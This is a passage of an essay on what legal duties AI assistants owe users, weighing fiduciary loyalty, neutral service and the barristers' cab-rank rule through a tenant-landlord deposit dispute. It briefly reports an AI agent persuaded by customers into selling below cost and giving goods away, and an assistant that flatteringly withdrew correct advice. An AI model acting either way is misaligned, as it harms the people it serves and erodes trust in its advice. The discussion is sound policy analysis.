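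Making assistants show their sources would help. Srinivasan, in a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, proposes a standard of "assistant neutrality" under which an assistant would disclose what it relied on, with links where possible, and users could easily change which assistant their phone's button opens. She thinks the US Federal Trade Commission could require this under its existing powers over unfair methods of competition. This is neutrality between websites and between assistants, so an assistant could still take its user's side. But a list of sources shows only what the assistant used, so a shopper who sees a link to the owner's shop still doesn't know about the $28 kit.

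### Information fiduciaries

The longest debate about making technology companies loyal concerns social media and search. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) proposed the idea as a way to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment. Balkin (2015) argued that many online services resemble fiduciaries because they encourage users' trust and keep their operations secret, while users can't monitor what happens to their information. He thought the companies' duties might be narrower than a lawyer's and should depend on the kind of trust each business invites. By that reasoning, a company selling an agent that reads a person's email would owe its users more than a company that stores holiday photographs.

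Balkin saw loyalty and fair treatment as going together. In 2016 he and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, proposed a "grand bargain" under which companies would promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly against users or to abuse their trust. David Pozen, who became one of the proposal's leading critics, discussed it in an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Pozen agreed that the law should do something about dominant platforms but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right response. They published this critique while more than a dozen Democratic senators were backing a bill based on Balkin's idea. Their main example was Facebook, which differs from a paid assistant in ways that affect some of their objections but not others.

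### Which objections apply to a paid assistant

Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. In *Symposium*, a blog post summarising their article, Khan and Pozen warned that owing duties to users as well could create "deeply divided loyalties". Balkin replied in 2020 that the two sets of duties are fully consistent.

Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* explained why in more detail the following year. Most of these companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue profit within the law. They can't break a legal duty to users even if doing so would be profitable, just as they can't ignore a tax. Goldman Sachs manages more than $1 trillion for clients to whom it owes fiduciary duties, while its directors serve its shareholders. When the toy retailer eToys sued the bank over its stock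 market flotation, the court held that Goldman owed eToys fiduciary duties and saw no conflict with the duties of Goldman's directors.

Tuch's answer seems right, and it applies equally well to AI companies. But it depends on the duty being a legal one. If a provider only promises to be loyal, its directors can drop the promise when it becomes expensive.

Advertising was a more serious problem for a duty of loyalty. Khan and Pozen argued that Facebook has little reason to put users first when only advertisers pay it, and that no such duty could work without dismantling that business model. Tuch replied that courts often impose fiduciary duties on people with strong selfish motives, because that is when clients need protection. He accepted that a strict duty might force companies to change how they make money, but thought this could be good. Balkin also wrote in 2020 that his model would transform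 existing businesses.

A subscription removes much of this conflict, but only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. How they pay also matters. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, argue that conflicts arise when revenue depends on what an assistant does, and that a provider can avoid them by charging for the fact that people use it. A commission on purchases creates such a conflict, and so does the metered pricing that Altman described. If the tenant pays by the token, an assistant that turns one short letter into five drafts earns its provider about five times as much. A flat monthly fee has the opposite fault, because the provider saves money when the assistant does less. Both conflicts are milder than the one a hidden commission creates, and customers can see them.

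Khan and Pozen also objected that Facebook doesn't do what a doctor or lawyer does. Like a carrier, it gives people access to a communications network without exercising expert judgement for them, and it collects far more information than the service needs. An assistant that reads the tenant's lease and advises on a settlement does use judgement about one person's affairs, and it needs the lease to do so. Their objection to treating Facebook as a fiduciary is therefore an argument for giving assistants a duty of loyalty.

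Doubts about consent remain. Surveys found that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it was classifying their interests. Tuch points out that lawyers' clients can consent to most conflicts of interest, and companies bound by a similar duty would probably ask their users to do the same. If clicking "I agree" counted as consent, a provider could mention its commissions in the terms of service and keep taking them. A statute should require the assistant to disclose a commission when it makes the recommendation, and the statute could ban some conflicts completely.

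The objection about market power applies fully to assistants. Khan and Pozen thought most of the harm came from Facebook's business model combined with its dominance, and feared that fiduciary duties would distract legislators from addressing either. Khan had separately examined the case for breaking up such companies, which would remove their motive to steer customers instead of asking them to resist it. Balkin answered that his model did not replace competition law, and that competition law alone would leave threats to privacy in place. In return for their immunity from lawsuits over users' posts, he wanted companies to accept fiduciary duties, let other services connect to theirs, and open their algorithms to inspectors.

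A perfectly loyal assistant could still cost more than the tenant can afford, or belong to a provider that refuses to serve tenants. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on loyalty alone, but it doesn't show that a provider with carriers' duties should be free to betray its users.

### Proposals for loyal assistants

The simplest proposals prohibit disloyalty without defining perfect service. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog would bar companies from designing digital tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Their article, *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), suggests the law could presume certain practices disloyal and let the company prove otherwise. An undisclosed commission would be a good candidate for this presumption, because the provider knows what it was paid and the user doesn't.

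Aguirre and colleagues ask for more. They define an AI system as loyal to the extent that it minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain, and prioritises its user's interests. They want designers to remove clear conflicts where possible, because they expect disclosures to end up in contracts nobody reads or in notices so frequent that people ignore them. A loyal assistant would also let the user or an auditor see its aims and adjust the balance between them, such as between price and speed. The tenant could then tell it that getting most of the money this month matters more than getting all of it next year.

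They admit that a court would struggle to decide what is in a user's best interest. They suggest separating disloyalty, such as a bad recommendation that earns the provider a kickback, from cases where the assistant misunderstood what the user wanted. This is a sensible place for the law to start, since an auditor can look for kickbacks without deciding what is best for the user.

Loyalty to a user can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has arranged dinner with both his wife and the UN secretary-general on the same evening, and his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that an assistant that really reflected its user's values would also respect his manners and his concern for other people. This reply assumes a considerate user, and they concede that bad people would use loyal assistants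 for bad ends. They therefore want the assistant to give other people's interests some minimum weight whatever its user says, and to have firm ethical limits.

Kapoor and colleagues are more concerned with who controls the assistant. They classify intermediaries by whether they represent one party or go between several, whose interests they advance, and how far they shape what the parties can do. Carriers and today's large platforms both go between people, but carriers shape very little, while the platforms shape nearly everything and take a share for themselves. They expect most AI agents to work like these platforms unless someone intervenes, and propose "agent advocates" that would represent only their users.

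They don't think users should have to trust a large provider to stay loyal, because it could change its strategy. An agent advocate might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, using a model that anyone can download. The tenant could then keep the same agent, and its record of the dispute, even if a provider closed their account. But useful models still need more computing power than most people own, so the proposal depends on public support for models and computing capacity. Small companies that built agent advocates would also have a profit motive, and might act against their users' interests once they had enough users.

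An agent advocate would depend on the platforms it uses having carrier-like duties. Suppose the tenant's inspection report is on a property website that admits its own agent and blocks everyone else's. The tenant's agent could not get the report, however loyal it was. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and compare this to net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour some websites' traffic over others'. The website would have to give all agents equal access, while each agent would still have a duty of loyalty to its own user.

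They call agent advocates a Pareto improvement on the present path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim is too strong, since they accept that such agents might embolden malicious users. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

An agent with good intentions can still fail its user if the other side can persuade it to give in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Nobody had bribed Claude, and it had no competing product to promote. A tenant's agent with the same weakness could disclose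 every conflict of interest and still let the landlord keep the deposit. Newer models may be harder to manipulate, but an audit of loyalty should test the agent against a persuasive opponent.

The European Union's AI Act does little about any of this. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it doesn't adequately address how fairly agents' benefits are distributed or whether agents' decisions are fair. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and most agents don't automatically qualify. The EU has also postponed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

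### The providers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that combine parts of both duties. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes users from operators, the businesses that build products on the model. An operator may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it serves. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that harm them, and it should not help an operator discriminate against them illegally. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

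The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec generally rank developers' instructions above users'. Under these versions, the model should treat similar people and ideas consistently, which is close to the carrier's rule on equal terms. It also should not make OpenAI's revenue one of its goals, which is close to the fiduciary's rule on profits.

Under either set of rules, a letting agency could offer tenants a chatbot that arranges repairs and declines to discuss deposits, but it could not have the chatbot lie about the deadline for returning them. These rules protect tenants from the worst treatment but fall well short of a lawyer's loyalty, since the chatbot need not mention a claim that a tenant has overlooked. The companies can also change the rules at any time, and a user harmed by a breach may have no legal claim.

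### Whether neutral service should replace loyalty

The best argument for neutral service is that loyalty may benefit users individually but harm them collectively. Suppose the tenant and the landlord are disputing an $1,800 deposit. If both send plain letters, the tenant gets back $1,200 and the landlord keeps $600. If only one sends a forceful letter, $200 shifts to that side. If both do, the split is the same as with two plain letters. Writing a forceful letter and dealing with the longer dispute costs the sender $50. The table shows what each of them ends up with, the tenant first.

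| | Landlord sends a plain letter | Landlord sends a forceful letter |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant sends a plain letter | $1,200 / $600 | $1,000 / $750 |
| Tenant sends a forceful letter | $1,350 / $400 | $1,150 / $550 |

Each side does better by sending a forceful letter, whatever the other does. But if both send one, each ends up $50 worse off than if neither had. Across a million disputes, that wastes $100 million. The waste was limited when only a few people could afford lawyers. An assistant with more than a billion users could give everyone an advocate, and courts, employers and public offices would have to read what those advocates wrote. Neutral service would keep both sides in the top left corner of the table, where neither sends a forceful letter.

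But it would do so only if neither of them could get help elsewhere. A landlord with a lawyer can still send a forceful letter, which moves them both to the top right corner. The tenant then gets $1,000, $150 less than with a loyal assistant. Neutral service therefore denies forceful help only to people who have no other adviser.

The table also assumes that both sides would have written competent letters anyway. Many tenants would have sent nothing because they didn't know the law or were afraid of the landlord. For them, a loyal assistant could mean a fair result instead of the loss of the whole deposit. Aguirre and colleagues similarly argue that consumers can't match large companies' information without a tool they trust.

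Loyalty also doesn't always produce more conflict. A good lawyer often tells a client to give up. If the tenant's dog really did ruin the floor, a loyal assistant should say so and advise against a hearing, even if the tenant wants encouragement. The assistant in *PersonaChatBench* that withdrew correct financial advice when its client objected was agreeable but left the client worse off. An assistant that flattered a billion users would start many pointless disputes without serving those users loyally.

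Much of the harm people fear from partisan assistants would come from false claims, threats and made-up evidence. A duty of honesty towards the other side would rule these out, and lawyers already work under such limits. The duty wouldn't reduce the number of honest letters, so courts and tribunals may have to limit the length of letters or give both sides a shared form to fill in, as some already do for people without lawyers.

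Three of the four parts of loyalty are compatible with neutral service. A mediator, for example, favours neither side but still must not take secret commissions, hide a conflict of interest or exploit what the parties reveal in confidence. Replacing loyalty with neutrality would therefore justify changing only the fourth part, the duty to use judgement for the client. A law that also dropped the other three would not protect users in cases like the $40 repair kit.

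Even that one change makes sense only in some settings. If the tenant and the landlord together ask for a fair settlement, the assistant has two clients and should favour neither. It should also favour neither when a tribunal asks it to summarise the evidence. When the tenant alone asks for help getting the deposit back, the assistant should take the tenant's side, but honestly. It should also make clear which role it is playing, because a tenant who mistakes a mediator for an advocate may reveal the lowest figure they would accept.

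## Accepting every client and taking each one's side

English barristers have long had a duty to accept clients and a duty to take each client's side. The two duties rarely conflict because the first governs whether a barrister takes a case and the second how she argues it.

### How the cab-rank rule works

The duty to accept is called the cab-rank rule, after licensed taxi drivers, who may not turn away a passenger without good reason. Its origins are uncertain. *The Cab Rank Rule* (Flood and Hviid, 2013) recounts that John Cook, who prosecuted Charles I, argued at his own trial that he had been obliged to take any brief that came with a proper fee. The argument failed, and he was executed.

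The current rule is Rule C29 in the Bar Standards Board's *Part 2*, the code of conduct for barristers in England and Wales. It applies when a professional client, usually a solicitor, sends instructions to a particular self-employed barrister, or to a named lawyer in a firm the Board regulates. If the work suits the lawyer's experience, seniority and field, the lawyer must accept it regardless of who the client is, what the case is about, whether the case is privately or publicly funded, and what the lawyer thinks of the client's character or guilt.

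If a solicitor sends a tenant's deposit claim to a housing barrister who is free on the day of the hearing, the barrister has to take the case, even if she thinks most tenants are careless and most deposit claims petty.

Rule C30 lists the exceptions. To protect the client, a barrister must refuse a case if she lacks the competence or time for it, has a conflict of interest or can't remain independent. Other exceptions protect the barrister, who need not cancel an existing engagement, take on a risk she can't insure, do foreign work, or act for a solicitor who is unlikely to pay. She may also refuse if nobody has offered her a proper fee, unless she ignored the solicitor's fee proposal.

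Rule C28 is broader and applies even when no solicitor is involved. It forbids barristers to withhold their services because they or the public find the case objectionable or the client's opinions unacceptable, or because of the source of the client's legitimate funding.

Once the barrister has accepted a client, rule C15 requires her to promote the client's interests "fearlessly and by all proper and lawful means". She must disregard her own interests and the consequences for anyone else, and she can't let an employer or the solicitor limit her judgement about how best to serve the client. If she acts for several clients, she must be able to serve each as if that client were her only one.

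A barrister's duties to the court, to honesty and to her own independence override her loyalty to the client. Under rule C9 she may not mislead anyone, draft a factual claim that her client's instructions don't support, or make an argument she doesn't consider properly arguable. She may allege fraud only with clear instructions and credible supporting material.

The cab-rank rule doesn't cover members of the public who approach a barrister directly. Nearly everyone approaches an assistant directly, so an AI provider would need a broader rule. The Board consulted on extending the rule to direct clients, and Legal Futures' *“Complete backing” for not extending cab-rank rule to public access work* reports that every respondent opposed this because barristers might stop taking such clients. A barrister without a solicitor has to do more of the work of organising the case. A provider already deals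 directly with the public and can serve another user at little extra cost, so this objection is much weaker for AI.

### Why acceptance implies no endorsement

If a barrister must take every suitable case, nobody can infer her opinions from the cases she takes. Suppose half of all barristers sympathise with a tenants' union. If they could choose their clients, perhaps 90% of the sympathisers and 30% of the others would agree to represent it. There would then be a 75% chance that a barrister acting for the union sympathised with it. If every barrister had to accept, the chance would stay at 50%.

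The cab-rank rule also protects clients, because a barrister who might otherwise lose friends or other work over an unpopular case can tell anyone who complains that the rule required them to take it. American lawyers can't say this, because they may decline clients. Their model rules do state that representing someone is not an endorsement of the person's views or activities, but *The "Cab Rank Rule": A Fresh View*, a 2013 defence of the rule by three barristers, points out that a member of the public would naturally ask the lawyer, "Couldn't you say no?"

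The protection is incomplete even in England. HK01's *大律師公會丹麥出席研討會 毛樂禮關注律師受壓力或致寒蟬效應* (2026) reports that at a conference in October 2026, Kirsty Brimelow, chair of the barristers' professional body, the Bar Council, objected to people calling barristers in human-rights cases "lefty lawyers". The public may not know the rule, or may suspect that barristers find ways around it.

A provider that had to accept both a tenants' union and a landlords' association could truthfully say that the leaflets its assistant writes for them don't express the company's views. If it turned away lawful campaigns it disliked, people could reasonably assume it approved of the political customers it kept.

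### Whether the rule works

Flood and Hviid wrote their report for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They concluded that the cab-rank rule was really a principle, and that having it as a rule was redundant. It covered only about 12,000 self-employed barristers, when there were about 150,000 solicitors. It had so many exceptions that a reluctant barrister could easily find one. The Bar Standards Board told them it had disciplined no barristers under the main paragraph of the rule. One barristers' clerk told them he hadn't thought about the rule for twenty years.

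Flood and Hviid also thought the rule addressed the wrong problem. Barristers had been reluctant to defend the men accused of the Birmingham pub bombings in the 1970s, but by 2013 notorious clients were attractive because they brought publicity. The obstacle to getting a barrister was money. Flood and Hviid quote a clerk who complained that, in some criminal cases, a defence barrister received £203 plus tax for all preparation and hearings if the defendant pleaded guilty before or on the first day of trial. Clerks tried to steer their barristers away from such work, and the rule did little to stop them because the Bar had declared that fees under the criminal legal aid scheme were not "proper" ones.

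*A Fresh View* replied that most unpopular clients aren't famous, and that a thief who robs an old lady, for example, can't offer a barrister publicity. It also found that the Board had records of six complaints and had upheld one. Mark Mullins, a Christian barrister, had refused to represent a gay man in an immigration case, and a tribunal reprimanded him. Flood and Hviid had mentioned the same case in an endnote to their report, although they wrote in the summary that there was no evidence of enforcement.

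Six complaints could mean that barristers obey the rule or that nobody notices when they don't. The three barristers cite a survey in which 26 of 34 respondents thought the rule effective, but the sample was small and drew heavily on the legal profession. Neither side had a count of the clients barristers had refused, so the evidence doesn't show how often the rule leads barristers to accept clients they would otherwise turn away.

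*A Fresh View* is more persuasive about large clients. Banks and regulators would like the barristers they use never to act against them, and some have offered fees for that promise. Solicitors have no cab-rank rule, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority had begun to hire only solicitors who promised not to act against it in disciplinary cases. The cab-rank rule lets a barrister tell a bank that she must represent its opponent. A similar rule could help an AI provider refuse if a landlords' association offered it a large contract on condition that it stop serving tenants.

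Matheson (2025) describes another objection, made by the barrister Patrick O'Connor, that the rule works as "first come, first served" and so favours people with money and experience of the legal system. This is a fair criticism of the rule for barristers, because one barrister can't appear in two courts at once. But an assistant can serve the landlord without making the tenant wait, provided there is enough computing capacity.

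The cab-rank rule faced a public challenge in March 2023, when more than 120 lawyers announced that they would not prosecute peaceful climate protesters or act for companies pursuing fossil fuel projects. Kingsley Napley's *Should ‘good’ barristers be allowed to decline to act for ‘bad’ clients?* (2023) reports that 18 barristers signed a declaration that they intended to break the rule, and that some reported themselves to the regulator. The regulator decided to take no action unless they refused a case, according to Legal Futures' *No cab-rank rule breach*.

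The signatories accepted that a barrister who defends a guilty person usually serves the greater good by helping to make the trial fair, but denied that this was true of helping new fossil fuel projects. Jolyon Maugham, one of the signatories, said barristers often used the rule to excuse "self-interested decisions to act for wealthy rogues", according to The Global Legal Post's *Professional vandalism or conscientious objection*.

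In *A statement from the Chair of the Bar Nick Vineall KC*, Vineall answered that barristers need no exception for conscience because representing people doesn't mean agreeing with them. Some supporters of the declaration had cited the exception for barristers who can't remain independent. Vineall thought it might just conceivably apply to someone with very strong feelings about the climate, but that barrister could then neither prosecute nor defend protesters.

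That is a useful test for AI providers too. If a provider claimed that its assistant couldn't handle rent control responsibly, a rule could let it withdraw from the subject, but only if it stopped helping both sides. If it kept writing leaflets for the tenants' union, it would seem to want the union to win.

Later in 2023 the Legal Services Board said the rule seemed "relatively straightforward" to avoid and its defenders might be giving the public false assurance (Legal Futures' *“Relatively straightforward” for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*). A legislature that copied the rule for AI should therefore copy few of its exceptions. It should also require providers to record why they refused someone, which would supply the evidence both sides lacked in 2013.

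### American lawyers and public defenders

American lawyers can generally decline a client for any reason that discrimination law allows, although their professional rules encourage them to represent unpopular people. Lawyers need good cause to avoid a court appointment. *A Fresh View* left open how well this arrangement worked and whether a few courageous lawyers carried most of the burden. The American system shows that lawyers can be loyal without having to accept everyone, though it's unclear whether everyone can find a loyal lawyer.

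The United States partly fills the gap for criminal defendants with public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who can't afford a lawyer. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to poor people facing serious charges. A public defender has little choice of clients and owes each one the same loyalty that a privately paid lawyer would.

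Many public defenders have far too little time to act on their duty to take each client's side. A standard from 1973 allowed one lawyer to handle 150 felony cases a year. The National Public Defense Workload Study, which the research organisation RAND published with several partners in 2023, estimated that even a less serious felony needs about 35 hours of a lawyer's time. At that rate, a lawyer working full time, or about 2,080 hours a year, could properly handle about 59 cases. A client whose lawyer meets them for only ten minutes before a guilty plea gets little defence, even if the lawyer is loyal.

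Organisation and pay matter as well as time. In Philadelphia, one murder defendant in five was assigned, nearly at random, to the public defenders' office, and courts appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012) found that the public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19% compared with the appointed lawyers. The appointed lawyers received low, mostly flat fees and tended to work alone, while the defenders worked in teams and had investigators.

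A provider could fail its users in the same way. It might admit every tenant to a free tier and train the assistant to be loyal to them, but allow so little computing per request that the assistant never reads the whole lease. A duty to accept everyone and take their side therefore needs to include the carrier's duty of adequate service.

### Impartial reasons for taking sides

Fairness can sometimes require someone to be partial, though this may seem odd. Suppose a person has to choose the rules for deposit disputes without knowing whether she will be a tenant or a landlord, a device the philosopher John Rawls made famous. She has good reason to give both sides equal weight.

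An impartial person could choose a system in which each side has a helper who favors it, because that treats both sides better than a system in which everybody tries to be a judge. A neutral official with a hundred files could miss the email that proves a tenant's case, while someone working for the tenant would look for it. The English judge Lord Pearce observed in 1967 that people whose cases seem hopeless sometimes turn out to be right. A court can discover this only if somebody presents the case properly.

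Her reasoning depends on both sides having a helper. If only landlords have one, its partiality adds to an advantage they already have, and tenants have no reason to accept the arrangement. The duty to accept everyone therefore helps justify the assistant's loyalty. A provider that turned away tenants couldn't defend its assistant's loyalty to landlords by comparing it to a barrister's.

The argument is weaker when no judge will ever hear the case, and most deposit disputes end with letters. In *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, Pepper (1986) offered a defence based on individual autonomy, equality and diversity, which doesn't depend on a trial. People use the law to make wills, start businesses and get their money back, and they often need a lawyer to do so. If lawyers helped only with lawful aims they approved of, people's legal rights would depend on their lawyers' morals. Pepper argued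 that if conduct is bad enough to prevent, a legislature should make it illegal, where everyone can see the rule and argue about it.

Critics often argue that loyal lawyers mainly benefit the rich. Pepper answered that letting lawyers screen clients on moral grounds wouldn't make access any more equal. A poor tenant with only one lawyer to ask would suffer more from a refusal than a landlord who could try ten.

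Luban (1986), in *The Lysistratian Prerogative*, replied that it can be good for people to make their own choices even when some of their choices are bad, so a lawyer who helps with a cruel but lawful plan has still helped with something cruel. His title refers to a Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war, and he thought lawyers should likewise be able to withhold their help. He cited Abraham Lincoln, who reportedly told a man that he could win him $600 from a widow with six children, but advised him to try making the money some other way.

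Luban also doubted that everything legal is acceptable. He argued that legislatures leave many nasty things legal because a ban would be hard to word or enforce, and that they rely partly on other people refusing to join in. Gillers (1986) asked why lawyers should be exempt if a client's lawful conduct can be immoral and so can the conduct of an agent who knowingly assists it.

Luban seems right that the role doesn't excuse everything. But his remedy works much better for individual lawyers than for a large AI provider. When Lincoln sent the man away, Illinois had other lawyers with different consciences. A provider's refusal applies to all its users at once, and the decision is made by staff they never meet. That is much closer to the private lawmaking Pepper feared.

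An assistant could follow Lincoln's example in a milder form. Suppose the tenant has missed the deadline for disputing the deduction, so the landlord may legally keep money that he admits he isn't owed. The assistant could tell him that keeping it would be unfair and offer to draft a letter returning it. If he still wants to rely on the deadline, the assistant should probably help him, because deadlines are part of the law and the tenant would want help using one too. It should refuse only to prevent serious harm, such as a plan to frighten a sick tenant out of her home with a stream of technically lawful notices.

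### Opponents served by one provider

A large provider, unlike a barrister, would often serve both sides of a dispute. If 40% of tenants and 40% of landlords used the same assistant, and chose it independently of each other, it would advise both sides in 16% of disputes.

An American law firm could not accept every client and take each one's side. Under the model rules that most states have adopted in some form, one lawyer's conflict of interest usually extends to every lawyer in the firm. If one partner represents a landlord, another generally can't represent the tenant against him, and the clients can't consent to it if the dispute is in court. Colleagues share files, talk to each other and divide the profits, so a client has good reason to worry if the same firm also works for the other side.

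A set of English chambers can look like a single firm, but it is a group of self-employed barristers who share premises and clerks. Two of them can argue opposite sides of the same case because each has their own clients, earns their own fees and is responsible for their own work. The Bar Standards Board warns that chambers may mislead the public if their branding makes them look like one firm. Flood and Hviid thought the separation was partly a fiction, since chambers increasingly organise their members' work and careers collectively.

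Many American states let a real estate brokerage represent both the buyer and the seller of a house if both consent, although some, including Florida, forbid it. The brokerage collects commission from both sides and has a strong interest in completing the sale. An agent who acts for both usually can't advise either one on what price to hold out for. Giving each side its own agent from the same brokerage doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker* (2016), the buyer and seller of a Malibu mansion had separate agents from one brokerage, and the buyer complained that the seller's agent hadn't told him about doubts over the mansion's size. The California Supreme Court held that the seller's agent shared the brokerage's duty to disclose such facts to the buyer.

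Separate sessions of one model have something in common with all three. Like barristers in chambers, they can work without seeing each other's papers. A session has no access to another user's conversation unless the provider has stored it and passes it on, so the separation can be stricter than between two colleagues who share a workplace. But the sessions aren't independent professionals, because one company trained the model, sets the prices and can change how the model behaves for everyone. If the model gets the law on worn floors wrong, both letters will contain the same mistake. In those respects the provider is more like a law firm, and if it earns a fee for each settlement, it also has the estate agent's incentive.

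Applying the law firm's rule would nevertheless be a mistake. To find conflicts, the provider would have to search its users' private conversations for people who were arguing with each other. It couldn't ask the landlord to consent without revealing that the tenant had sought advice. And if it had to turn away whichever side came second, a landlord with 500 flats could stop his tenants from getting help by describing each tenancy to the assistant before any dispute began.

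The rule for chambers is a better starting point, but the provider should have to earn it by meeting conditions that self-employed barristers meet more or less automatically:

- It keeps each side's information out of the other's session, and out of any training that could reveal it.
- It gives both sides equal skill when they use the same tier.
- It earns nothing that depends on who wins or whether they settle.
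- It tells every user that the same assistant may be helping their opponent.

An auditor could test the first condition by opening accounts for an invented tenant and landlord. In half the trials, the tenant would tell the assistant the lowest settlement they would accept. If the assistant advised the landlord to make lower offers in those trials than in the others, information would be leaking between the accounts.

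No barrier can stop the landlord from asking the assistant what a tenant in this position would probably accept. The guess may be unusually good because the same model advises the tenant. But the tenant can ask the same question about the landlord, so this is a serious problem only if one of them has a much better version of the model.

If the provider has a stake in the dispute, for example because it owns the letting agency holding the deposit, it should also have to tell the tenant about it immediately and suggest another adviser.

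Opposing barristers may soon routinely use the same AI model to draft their arguments. The Bar Standards Board's guidance of May 2026 permits barristers to use AI but holds them personally responsible for the results, according to Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance. Should The SRA Follow Suit?* (2026). Each client could therefore still hold their own barrister responsible for a bad argument. A tenant with only an AI assistant would need the assistant's provider to accept that responsibility.

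### The deposit case

Suppose the tenant lived in the flat for four years. The floor has a deep scratch, which would cost $600 to repair, and the finish has worn thin everywhere else, which would cost $1,200 to fix. The landlord has kept the whole $1,800. Local law lets him charge a reasonable amount for damage, but not for ordinary wear.

Both have told the assistant things in confidence. The tenant made the scratch while moving a wardrobe and would accept $1,000 to settle. The landlord knows the finish was already worn when the tenant moved in and would return up to $1,300 to avoid a hearing.

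Under neutral service, the assistant gives the tenant and the landlord the same note, explaining that the landlord can probably charge for the scratch but not for the worn finish, so about $1,200 should go back to the tenant. That works well if both accept it. But the tenant asked for a letter demanding the money. A neutral letter would have to include the landlord's best argument, that a repaired patch will stand out unless he refinishes the boards around it, so the tenant could end up telling him something he had never considered.

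An assistant with unlimited loyalty says whatever might help its client. In the tenant's letter, it claims that the scratch was there from the start and accuses the landlord of fraud. In the landlord's letter, it describes the floor as newly finished and attaches an inflated quote. An adjudicator who reads both can't trust either, and the side with the more convincing lies may win. If the assistant also used the tenant's secret to help the landlord, it would tell him to offer exactly $1,000. The tenant would accept and get $200 less than in the neutral result, without knowing why.

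Equal access with bounded loyalty gives each client a real advocate who has to be honest. The barristers' code offers a precedent for handling the tenant's awkward secret. If a client privately confesses to a crime but pleads not guilty, the barrister may test whether the prosecution's evidence is reliable but may not suggest that someone else did it. The assistant can likewise keep the tenant's confidence without building a false story around it.

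| | Tenant's letter | Landlord's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | May argue that the floor was old, so the landlord should charge only $300. Must not claim that the scratch was already there. | May ask for the full $600 and enclose a genuine quote. Must not inflate the cost. |
| Worn finish | May argue that this is ordinary wear and the landlord must pay for it. Must not claim that the finish was perfect when the tenant left. | May ask for $300 towards blending the repair into the boards around it. Must not claim that the finish was new when the tenant arrived. |
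| Next step | May say that the tenant will go to the tribunal. Must not allege fraud without evidence. | May say that he will defend the deduction. Must not threaten an untruthful reference. |

In their letters, the tenant therefore asks for $1,500 and the landlord offers $900. Both positions are defensible, and each party would privately accept the midpoint, $1,200. They might not settle at exactly that amount, since one may be more patient or need the money sooner. Neither letter reveals what its sender would accept or contains a lie to hide it.

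The assistant should also tell the tenant, in private, that admitting to the scratch may be the better tactic, because an adjudicator is more likely to believe someone who concedes $300 than someone who avoids the subject. The tenant decides, and the assistant should write a good letter either way.

Some users will push for more. Barrister Magazine's *Ethics culture remains strong at the Bar* reports a Bar Council survey in which 51% of responding barristers said that client pressure to act unethically had caused problems. If the tenant insists on writing that the scratch was already there, the assistant should refuse to include that sentence, explain why, and offer to finish the rest. It should not warn the landlord, because the tenant spoke in confidence.

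The tenant can then add the false sentence by hand or try a less strict assistant. If the landlord does the same, an honest tenant who used the stricter assistant may end up worse off. Barristers have less of this problem because the same code binds opposing barristers. Honesty rules for assistants would likewise need to cover every large provider, or the least strict one would attract the users most willing to lie.
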